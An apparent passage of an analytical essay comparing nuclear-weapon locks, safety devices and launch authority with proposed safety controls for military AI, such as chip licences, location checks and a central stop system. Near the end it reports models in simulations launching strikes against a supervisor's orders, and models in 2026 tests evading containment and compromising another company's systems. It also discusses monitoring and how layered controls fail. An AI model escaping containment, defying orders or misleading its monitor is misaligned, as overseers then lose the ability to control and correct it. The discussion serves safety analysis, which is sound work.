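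Ding tests this on four cases, using documents and 20 interviews. The table lists the conditions his theory emphasizes alongside the political conditions that might explain the same results.

| Country | Technology at issue | Contact between weapons engineers | Political and legal position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic idea of a coded lock | Slight | Main enemy; already had nuclear weapons; no treaty yet | Shared in public and through scientists |
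| China, 1990s | Modern PALs | Growing until 1999 | Recognized nuclear state; American fear of espionage | Refused |
| Pakistan, 1998 to early 2000s | Modern PALs | Slight | Partner against terrorism; not a recognized nuclear state | Locks refused; reports differ on whether ideas were shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced safety and security methods | Close | Former enemy receiving American aid; recognized nuclear state | Shared |

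Earlier writers had looked mainly at politics and proliferation. In 1987 Dan Caldwell proposed sharing PALs, and Lewis ranks the article among the best arguments for doing so. In that view, the technology is no great obstacle, and a refusal to share it needs a political or legal explanation. In 1993 Steven Miller, a security specialist at Harvard, examined the problems of assisting new nuclear states. Three years later Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou used a formal model to compare assisting such a state with condemning it or attacking its weapons. For these writers, a state has to weigh the benefits of a safer arsenal against the encouragement its help might give countries that want the bomb.

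The United States shared the idea of the lock with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, which rules out the simple theory that states help only their friends. That makes the Soviet case look like Ding's best evidence, but it is also consistent with an explanation based on proliferation, since the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 13 years and needed no encouragement. The same explanation accounts for the cases of Russia, which inherited the Soviet weapons, and Pakistan, which had just defied American efforts to stop it from building a bomb.

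China is harder to explain in this way, because Washington refused to share with it even though it was a recognized nuclear state. Ding can point to the lack of trust between the two sides' engineers. But according to Hecker's memoir, American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other since the 1970s, and by 1994 the Chinese were showing the Americans more of their weapons program than any American had seen before. They were starting to build the kind of long working relationship that American and Russian engineers later developed, but their governments stopped them. The American government had encouraged such ties with Russia. Trust between engineers may be necessary for sharing complex technology, but it depends heavily on what officials allow, so explaining the refusal by a lack of trust doesn't really compete with the political explanation.

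Agnew's visit raises another difficulty for Ding's theory. A lock simple enough for McNaughton to describe in 1962 was still simple in 1982, so the theory implies that the United States should have been able to share it. Perhaps the basic idea was public by 1982 and China was asking for the details that were still secret, but Agnew does not say which kind of PAL his hosts had in mind. The request also came eight years before the period Ding studies, so it is a useful additional test but settles little.

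Pakistan fits the distinction between ideas and devices fairly well, if NBC's report is correct. The Americans could talk about how a lock works, but neither side would accept an American lock in a Pakistani warhead. But the law may be enough to explain the refusal, and Pakistan's fear of a kill switch would have been an obstacle even with a simple device. France, which is not one of the four cases, supports Ding's point that engineers can pass on complicated knowledge in small hints if they meet often enough. France was also an ally, however, so politics could also explain the result.

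These explanations cannot be separated using four cases, because the conditions tend to occur together. In Russia's case, for example, engineers were in close contact, relations with Washington were better, the country had legal status as a nuclear power, and the problem was urgent. Interviews can show how an exchange worked from day to day, but engineers who took part might give too much credit to personal trust and too little to decisions they never saw. The theory is more convincing about how a state can share a technology than about whether its leaders will choose to share it.

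Sharing also depends on whether the other country wants the technology. Britain could presumably have obtained American locks for its submarines but has chosen to do without them.

A government can avoid many of these problems for the simplest locks by publishing how they work. Lewis recalls that after Pakistan's 1999 military coup, a friend argued in an op-ed that year that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs. Any country could then build its own lock without having to trust American hardware or receiving a special reward from Washington. Publication would help much less with protection against tampering, because the details that help one country's engineers build it could help a thief elsewhere defeat it.

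## What dangers did the locks and safety devices leave in place?

Coded locks guard against unauthorized use and safety devices guard against accidents, but neither prevents a strike that is properly ordered by mistake. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because of a false warning, crews would receive valid codes, the locks would open as designed, and the strong links would receive the correct signals.

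### False warnings and valid orders

On November 9, 1979, computers at the headquarters that watched for attacks on North America showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

Leaders have so little time because the United States keeps the option of launching under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after sensors detect incoming warheads but before they land. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting and confirming the attack uses up part of that. Andreasen (2024), who worked on defense policy at the White House in the 1990s, writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that leaders might have only a few minutes to decide.

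Supporters of launch on warning argue that an enemy gains less from striking silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive. But submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president who waited could still retaliate. In *On the Brink*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents, Sagan argues that no policy he knows of requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a "hair trigger." In *Lt Gen Gebara Written Posture Statement*, Gebara told Congress on behalf of the Air Force that China is shifting toward launch on warning, which would leave its leaders with the same few minutes to decide whether to launch.

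A launch officer can use a code to check who sent an order, but not whether the sender had good reasons for it. In the United States, the President has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles in the 1970s, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him in 1975.

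Andreasen suggests limiting the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike and adding a system that could destroy missiles launched by mistake. Requiring a second official's consent would guard against a president who had misjudged the situation, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing either person. Requiring consent only for the first use of nuclear weapons would avoid most of this problem, because the country would not yet be under nuclear attack. This narrower rule would not help with a false warning, because a president who believed the warning would think the other side had already fired.

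### Authority given in advance

During part of the Cold War, some generals could also order a nuclear strike. On May 22, 1957, President Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him. He approved detailed instructions in late 1959, which Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the United States or to a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on large American forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc armies overran American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could use nuclear weapons first.

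Eisenhower tried to keep this authority narrow. It applied only until a commander could reach the President or a successor, and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. He thought giving such power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out." Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the allies would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. The public did not learn of the arrangement until the 1980s.

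Commanders still had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). President Kennedy was ordering locks for NATO weapons while some generals could lawfully decide to fire. One was Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command, whose stability a former subordinate doubted. If Power had wrongly believed that the conditions for using his authority had been met, a lock whose code he held would not have stopped him.

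Advance authority is meant to let the country retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders. This works only if the commanders also have the codes or can get them. The declassified instructions date from before the locks, so they do not show how the government later handled this. Keeping the codes with a few senior commanders would still restrain the thousands of people below them, which was most of what Kennedy's advisers wanted in 1962. But it could not guarantee that only the President would decide whether to use the weapons. The public does not know whether any commander has such authority today.

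A crisis also weakens the locks. Bellovin describes a system in which air bases already hold encrypted codes, and suggests that a presidential message could carry the key to decrypt them. A president might want this quick release if an attack seemed close. Once the codes are released, the weapons depend on orders and discipline, as they did before they had locks, at a time when their crews are most likely to be frightened or cut off from headquarters.

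### Did safer weapons lead to riskier deployments?

People sometimes respond to a safety device by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Bellovin says the generals accepted locks in exchange for the freedom to move weapons closer to the front, but his lecture slides give no source.

Kennedy's decision in spring 1962 to resume sending weapons for allied forces is better evidence. The promise of locks helped justify a plan to triple the number of those weapons in Europe, even though the new warheads would arrive before the locks.

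Most of the other American evidence counts against the idea that safety devices encouraged riskier deployments. Armed allied aircraft stood on 15-minute alert in 1960, before any bomb had a PAL. The record of a June 1958 White House meeting, published with cuts by the National Security Archive, opens with plans to disperse weapons so that commanders in the field could get to them more easily. The Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968, before Sandia had worked out its new electrical safety design, and bombers came off ground alert in 1991, when the stockpile was safer than it had been in 1960. Fear of a surprise attack explains these changes better than confidence in the hardware does. Once safety devices existed, they may still have made risky deployments easier to defend, but nobody can say how long Congress would have tolerated unlocked weapons in Europe.

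Even where a lock does encourage dispersal, it can still reduce some dangers while increasing others. If a lock makes unauthorized use of each weapon ten times less likely, and commanders respond by sending out three times as many weapons, the total chance of unauthorized use falls by 70 percent. But a lock does nothing to prevent a truck crash or a fuel fire, so the chance of scattering plutonium roughly triples.

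### Sagan's argument

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody expects and trouble spreads too fast for operators to stop. Other scholars replied that a well-run organization can operate dangerous technology very safely if it trains its people, learns from mistakes and keeps backups. In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two views against formerly classified records of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow.

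One of Sagan's cases is the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 while flying as a backup for the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went off the air, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or something had broken. But if the bomber had crashed into the radar, headquarters might have lost contact with both at once. That could have caused a false alarm, because headquarters would also lose contact with both in a real attack.

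Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applies the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help a thief. A site with 10 guards has about a 1 percent chance of employing at least one such person, and a site with 50 has about a 5 percent chance. The larger force is better at stopping outside attackers, but it increases the danger from insiders. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking.

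The Polaris warhead supports this argument only in part. When its mechanical safing corroded, the safeguard created a new fault, as Sagan would expect, but that fault made the weapons fail harmlessly. A device that can fail only in this way weakens deterrence without making an accidental explosion more likely.

Sagan also argues that organizations hide their faults, or fail to look for them. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Larry Welch, a retired general who led an investigation, told senators that inspections had become "too thin" to show whether units were ready. PALs could not have prevented the mistake, because nobody was trying to arm the weapons.

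The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), an independent federal agency that oversees safety at weapons plants, investigated after a confidential complaint in April 2024. It interviewed about 40 current and former employees of Sandia and the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts. Several people at Sandia said that managers had punished them for raising concerns about safety or quality, or that they feared this punishment. Some described losing duties, getting poor reviews or being left out of important meetings.

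The investigators also found weaknesses in how engineers checked safety components. One authorization let the Kansas City plant use more than 300 gauges that might not have been accurate enough. In other cases, engineers had approved several departures from a single part's design one at a time, without a formal, timely check of whether the combination could cause a problem. The Board found no immediate danger, and it cautioned that its small group of interviewees might not represent their organizations. But its findings fit Sagan's argument, especially since the work is secret and few outsiders could notice a fault if insiders stayed quiet. The Board suggested considering a record of minority technical opinions, like the one that helped reviewers question the SRAM-A missile in the late 1980s.

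*Beyond Normal Accidents* replies to Perrow's pessimism, and the reply also applies to part of Sagan's argument. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complicated. Engineers have other remedies. Sandia's weak links, for instance, depend on how a material behaves when heated, not on another layer of people or alarms. This reply works well for a bomb in a fire but less well for warning systems. The same paper notes that accidents can happen when every part works but the parts interact unsafely. In 1979, for example, the computers correctly displayed the data they received.

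In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan judges that the nuclear commands did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He does not conclude that the military was incompetent.

### What 80 years without an accidental detonation can prove

The strongest evidence against Sagan is that no American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. This clean record of about 80 years is compatible with a wide range of risks, though some people conclude from it that the system works. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were the same every year and independent of other years, the odds would be as follows.

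| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without an explosion | Average wait for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 20 years |
| 2 percent | 20 percent | 50 years |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 100 years |
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 1,000 years |

The record makes a risk of 5 percent a year very unlikely, but it cannot rule out 1 or 2 percent. It does favor lower figures, so someone who first thought 2 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now consider 0.1 percent about 4.6 times as likely. This evidence is useful, but it would not justify much confidence in a weapon whose failure could destroy a city.

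The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* argues similarly that people living with a 2 percent annual risk of nuclear war could not tell it from a 0.1 percent risk. The article also warns against simply compounding annual risks, because one year's risk depends on what happened before. The risk of an accident was higher when bombers flew on airborne alert with weapons that lacked strong links than it is today, so an average over 80 years probably understates the past danger and overstates the present one.

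Near misses provide more information than the count of explosions alone, but people interpret them differently. At Goldsboro in 1961, an optimist can point to the switch that held, while Sagan's supporters can point to the safeguards that the aircraft's breakup defeated together. The second reading is more useful to an engineer because it shows that those safeguards were not independent. Neither reading helps much in judging the danger of a mistaken order, which depends on warning systems and leaders rather than on the bombs.

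### The new fail-safe review

Congress took up this wider danger in the defense act for fiscal 2022, ordering an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. It was to be similar to an earlier review led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, which produced more than 50 recommendations. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the new review's aims included preventing the mistaken use of a weapon after a false warning. NTI had campaigned for the new review since 2020.

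NTI reports that the review covered all American nuclear systems and finished in 2024, and that Congress received a briefing. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* links to the 1992 Kirkpatrick report but to no public version of the new one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the new review recommended or whether the government has acted on it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (June 2025) examined whether commanders could keep control of nuclear forces after an attack. It is classified, and no censored version is available.

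Changes to the warheads themselves are slow. In December 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, finished altering the Navy's W88, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*. The work renewed the warhead's conventional explosive without switching to the insensitive kind. The NNSA does not expect to produce the first W93, a new submarine warhead, or the first warhead for a planned sea-launched cruise missile until the early to mid-2030s.

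Command systems are changing faster, as digital equipment replaces analog equipment from the Cold War. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) expects the new systems to be faster and more resilient, but also more exposed to cyberattack, electronic interference and tampering by suppliers. An intruder who could forge a warning or block a genuine order would not need to defeat a PAL. Hays adds that too many organizations share responsibility for the command system. According to SoS-VO's *NDAA Provision Looks to Close Cybersecurity Gaps in Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Congress used the fiscal 2024 defense act to create a group within the NNSA to plan an inventory of weapons systems at risk from cyberattack.

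Early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track missiles, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how they process and check information. The defense act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. Isabelle Williams, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), doubts that such a rule is enough, because a person may formally make the decision but rely on an AI system's assessment or have no time to question it. In 1979, officers could recognize a false alarm by checking separate sensors. Officers today would lose much of that protection if a single AI system interpreted all the sensors.

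## What does this history offer people who want safety controls in military AI?

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI." He was then a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it, and the founding director of a research center at Georgetown University, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. The phrase describes a goal but doesn't specify a device. A PAL lets someone have a weapon without being able to set it off. An equivalent for AI would let soldiers or allies hold a powerful AI system without being able to use it for purposes its owner had forbidden.

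Members of an online forum interested in AI risk had noticed this history earlier. They quoted passages on Harold Agnew's lock and the Joint Chiefs' objections from *Command and Control*, the journalist Eric Schlosser's 2013 history of American nuclear accidents. Ding, who quotes Matheny, is more interested in how one state might teach such controls to another.

Other writers draw on different parts of nuclear history. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, start from treaties in which rival states accept limits and check each other's compliance. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues instead for the model of civil nuclear power regulation, which can set a required level of safety and leave the method to the operator. Part of the PAL's appeal is that a government could put locks on its own AI systems without waiting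 for a treaty or a regulator.

### Locks on chips

The most capable AI models run on large numbers of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but only a few factories can make these chips, so they are an obvious place for a lock. Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a control built into AI chips or servers that limits or reports how people use them.

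A chip license is the version closest to a PAL. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, describes chips that would work only with a valid license. If licenses expired, the issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its license, without the holder's help. Gus Simmons of Sandia looked for a way to do this with nuclear weapons that a president had already unlocked, but never found one. Expiring licenses would also raise General Lemnitzer's old worry, because a force that lost contact with the issuer during a war could lose its AI systems too.

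A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

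The owner could still cheat by extracting the key and putting it in another machine near the server. Designers also want tamper response, in which a chip erases its keys when it detects that someone is opening it. Some nuclear weapons disable themselves in a similar way. Tamper response for AI chips is still mostly a research proposal.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have required location checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Bill Foster, a physicist in the House of Representatives who had designed chips, supported the same idea. Nvidia objected to compulsory controls, and that August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected back doors in a chip it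 sold there, a suspicion Pakistan had also held about American PALs.

But in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. By then the dispute was more about whether the government should require location checks than about whether they could work.

Chip locks would mainly restrain foreign buyers and smugglers. The American armed forces would presumably have valid licenses for their own chips, so the locks would restrain them no more than a PAL restrained a custodian who knew the code.

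### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Governments' clearest promises to keep humans in control of military AI concern nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Like the written orders to American units in Europe before 1962, both commitments govern people's conduct without building a lock into any machine.

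Arms control experts advised the NSCAI to support automated "tripwires" in advanced command systems. These would be closer to a lock, blocking escalatory moves until a person approved them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that all the experts' recommendations appeared in some form in the commission's 2021 report. That is evidence that the experts influenced the commission, but it doesn't show that anyone built a tripwire.

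A rule about the final decision also fails to cover much of what shapes that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. Its examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze images. The boundary between conventional and nuclear systems is also getting harder to draw. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for a shared command network is to bring nuclear communications into that network.

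*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that AI can help with jobs such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but puts meaningful human control of nuclear decisions first among its five principles. Maintenance might include both a model that predicts when a truck needs repair, which seems far from a launch decision, and one that judges which missile units are ready to move, which is much closer.

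For other weapons, the main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the services field them. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

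The NSCAI supported this approach. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its final report, it accepted that people must remain accountable for decisions to kill, but thought the kind of human involvement should depend on the time available, the situation and the weapon. According to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, the commission also thought existing Pentagon procedures could produce safe and reliable autonomous weapons, and it opposed a global ban.

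The word "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09, like "consistent with operational requirements" in the nuclear safety directive of 1960, lets the military decide how much control it can accept. John Pender's 1961 objection to the Joint Chiefs applies here too, because an outsider can't tell from such wording how much safety the military has given up. Nuclear weapons eventually got hardware that enforced part of the 1960 standard. Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for design and testing, but it doesn't specify a common device that would serve the same function as a PAL.

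### Limits set by the supplier

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The contract's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended them in a public statement on February 26. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the department on improving them. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep military contractors from using its models in their defense work. Anthropic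 sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The department had a serious argument. Unlike a private supplier, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. A weapon is also less dependable if its supplier can refuse a use in the middle of a war. The Joint Chiefs had objected in 1961 that whoever controlled a lock's codes could overrule a commander in the field, though that person would at least have been acting for the President.

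Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance need separate defenses. The weapons limit rests largely on a claim about reliability, which an engineer who knows a product's faults is well placed to make. Sandia made the same kind of claim when it warned the Air Force against bypassing a safety switch on the B61-5 bomb. The surveillance limit concerns what the government should be allowed to do with a product that works. That is a question for Congress and the courts, although a company can reasonably refuse to take part while they decide.

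Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes. According to OpenAI, it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and the models would run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operated. Keeping the models in the cloud adds a technical limit to the legal ones, because a drone cut off from the network could not depend on a model that existed only in a distant data center.

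The episode shows that a limit set by one supplier is weak when the buyer can go elsewhere. By contrast, the Air Force could not have gone to another company for a hydrogen bomb without a permissive action link.

### A central stop system

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a control it had built for its own research, which works somewhat like a permissive action link. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. When someone decides to intervene, the system halts the output within 35 seconds. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, explains that the computers running a model check whether it has permission to continue. They store the result of each check briefly, which causes the delay. The check works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a particular program.

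If Control Room fails, the models stop. A PAL has the same default, since the weapon stays locked until the crew enters a code. But a PAL requires the code only once, and the crew can then keep the weapon unlocked. Control Room can withdraw permission at any time because OpenAI owns the computers.

The 35 seconds are counted from the moment someone orders a stop. On September 20, 2026, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says its monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A faster switch would not shorten the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

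OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the stop system as part of a wider defense. Developers try to train the model to behave as intended, restrict what it can access, block dangerous requests and actions, and monitor what it does. During research, the company relies most on restriction and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff or customers use the model for real work, the model needs access to more systems to be useful, so the company relies more on training and automatic filters.

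These controls are expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it checks. Kennedy's largest PAL program had a one-time cost of $23.4 million, plus upkeep, but the cost of monitoring grows with use.

A military version would face the problem that kept coded locks off submarines. Armies expect to lose communications in a war, and an enemy could easily use jamming to disable a system that stops whenever it loses contact. But commanders couldn't recall a system that carries on without contact. Britain chose to let its submarines act alone, but it made that choice for four boats with carefully selected crews, whereas an army might have to make it for thousands of drones.

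### Where the comparison holds

Sandia's engineers took a working switch to Washington before any customer had asked for it, so the debate moved quickly to where the government should install it. Nvidia's location software and OpenAI's stop system also already exist, so officials can no longer dismiss either idea as impossible, though they can still object to the cost or to who controls it. But demonstrating a system doesn't create demand for it, and Sandia had to shelve its later, more advanced system because it had no customer.

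Both AI devices also do less than a PAL, which blocked the one act that mattered most. A location check can show that a chip is in Texas, but not whether its owner is using it to design a medicine or choose targets. A stop system works only if someone decides that a job is dangerous.

Congress could once turn a technical complaint into policy through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which ended in 1977. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members independent technical advice. Foster has the technical background but lacks the Joint Committee's powers.

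The NSCAI had expert members and staff, but it could only make recommendations. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former head of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, was a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. People with that experience know how such systems are built and bought, but they are also likely to find the existing procedures familiar and sensible. The Joint Committee reached its harsher judgment after its members went to see how custody worked in practice. Someone who wanted to repeat the Joint Committee's success would probably do better to seek inspection rights for a standing committee than another report.

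Commanders came to accept PALs because locked weapons could leave their bunkers earlier in a crisis. Some AI controls also offer users a benefit in return for accepting them. Nvidia's software, for example, lets data center owners track the performance of their chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* argues that no military wants an autonomous weapon that turns on its own side or commits war crimes without permission. It calls shared norms for testing such weapons before deployment "ambitious but possible," but doubts that states will give up autonomous weapons altogether, because automation lets them react faster than an enemy.

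Entering a PAL code delays a crew once, before the weapon is armed, whereas requiring a person to approve each target delays an autonomous weapon for every target and removes much of the speed for which the military bought it. Controls applied before a mission, such as testing or limits on where and when a weapon may attack, should therefore meet less resistance than controls that interrupt the mission.

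### Where it breaks down

Engineers built PALs deep inside bombs, but no one can build a lock into an AI model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned, in the same way. A thief who steals the weights can often remove the model's refusals with some further training. The thief can also make as many copies as the available chips will run, whereas a stolen warhead is only one weapon.

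Control over chips only partly makes up for this. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2023 essay in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison contrast nuclear weapons, which need large physical facilities, with AI, which is digital, changes much faster, and advances in smaller laboratories and computing clusters. Chip controls work best against a project that needs a huge number of chips, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer.

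One advantage of the speed of change in AI is that new safeguards can be installed quickly. The United States took about 14 years to finish fitting PALs in Europe, and weapons with known faults stayed on alert even longer. A company can install a new safeguard on all its servers in a day, although it can also release a new model that makes the safeguard obsolete.

Engineers could specify what a PAL had to do: close a circuit after the right code and leave it open after any other. AI developers instead train a model on examples and rewards and find out much of what it will do by testing it, but nobody can test every situation a war might produce.

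Verification is harder for the same reason. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. They could do this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

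OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports written, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models improve. This difficulty weakens the case for copying civil nuclear regulation, because even if a regulator sets a required level of safety, somebody still has to show that the system meets it.

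William Stevens's group at Sandia could not fully predict how a weapon would behave in a fire, so it relied on a barrier and a few predictable parts. AI developers face a larger version of this problem, and they can likewise put simple, predictable limits around a model they do not fully understand, for example by denying it any connection to a weapon's firing circuit.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a different method in a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Models would ask for a person's approval before any consequential action and would enforce this rule themselves. This is more flexible than a fixed barrier, since the model can recognize dangerous actions that no engineer listed. But it relies on the part of the system that people understand least. Sandia's experience is a reason to use it only in addition to an outside barrier.

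Outside barriers also have a weakness in military AI. A bomb's barrier has to keep out electricity, which engineers can define exactly. An AI system that recommends targets produces only text or marks on a map, and no barrier can easily sort good recommendations from bad ones. If officers approve the recommendations without checking them, disconnecting the model from the weapon achieves little.

Unlike a nuclear weapon locked by a PAL, an AI model may also try to get around its own controls. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders. All of them tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a similar study of 12 newer models, published in 2025, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and none of them controlled real systems. But OpenAI's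 *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal tests in 2026, its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

This makes the separation between safety and use control hard to maintain. Sandia set numerical targets only for safety, because a fire does not look for weaknesses as an adversary does. An AI system that works around its limits should be classed as an adversary, even if it does so only to complete its task.

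It also threatens the independence between layers that Sandia's pair of strong links relied on. A model skilled enough to get out of a restricted computer may also be better at misleading its monitor. If so, adding layers helps less than it would if they failed independently. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack its containment, much as Sandia once asked its own engineers to pick its locks. These attacks can reveal faults, but one model's failure to break out during a test does not prove that a later model will fail too.

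The last big difference is ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the weapons laboratories, and a president could order them to build a lock. Kennedy's order applied to every weapon under NATO command, so no laboratory lost business by adding a PAL. Private companies own the leading AI models and compete for customers, including the military. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support, but companies that follow such standards risk losing business to rivals that don't.

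### Advising from inside

Most of the people who improved nuclear weapons worked for the institutions that built or planned to use them. Agnew knew about the switch because he ran a weapons division. Fred Iklé could study unauthorized use because RAND had access to secret information. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a similar role by leading the technical work on controlling military AI. They argue that diplomats cannot write verifiable limits for systems that even their designers do not fully understand.

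Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) put more weight on independence. They urge universities to guard against harmful uses of their AI research while preserving their scientific freedom, and they recommend a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Few people employed to improve such weapons could campaign openly for such a ban.

Secrecy is a major drawback of working on safety from inside a weapons program. Bob Peurifoy could not publish what he knew about the SRAM-A missile, and he depended on managers who did not want to offend the agency that funded the laboratory. His inside knowledge was essential, but the missile came off alert only after a visiting senator and public hearings had brought the problem to people who could act on it.

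An adviser can also make a dangerous program easier to defend. The promise of locks helped Kennedy's officials justify sending about 1,000 more warheads to Europe for allied forces. Someone who adds a safeguard to a targeting system might likewise help a government buy more of those systems. But refusing to help may not stop the program. Armed allied aircraft were on alert before PALs existed, and the Pentagon found a new AI supplier within hours of breaking with Anthropic. An adviser who expects the deployment to happen anyway has a good reason to make it safer. That reason is weaker if the military is undecided and waiting for assurance that the system is safe enough.

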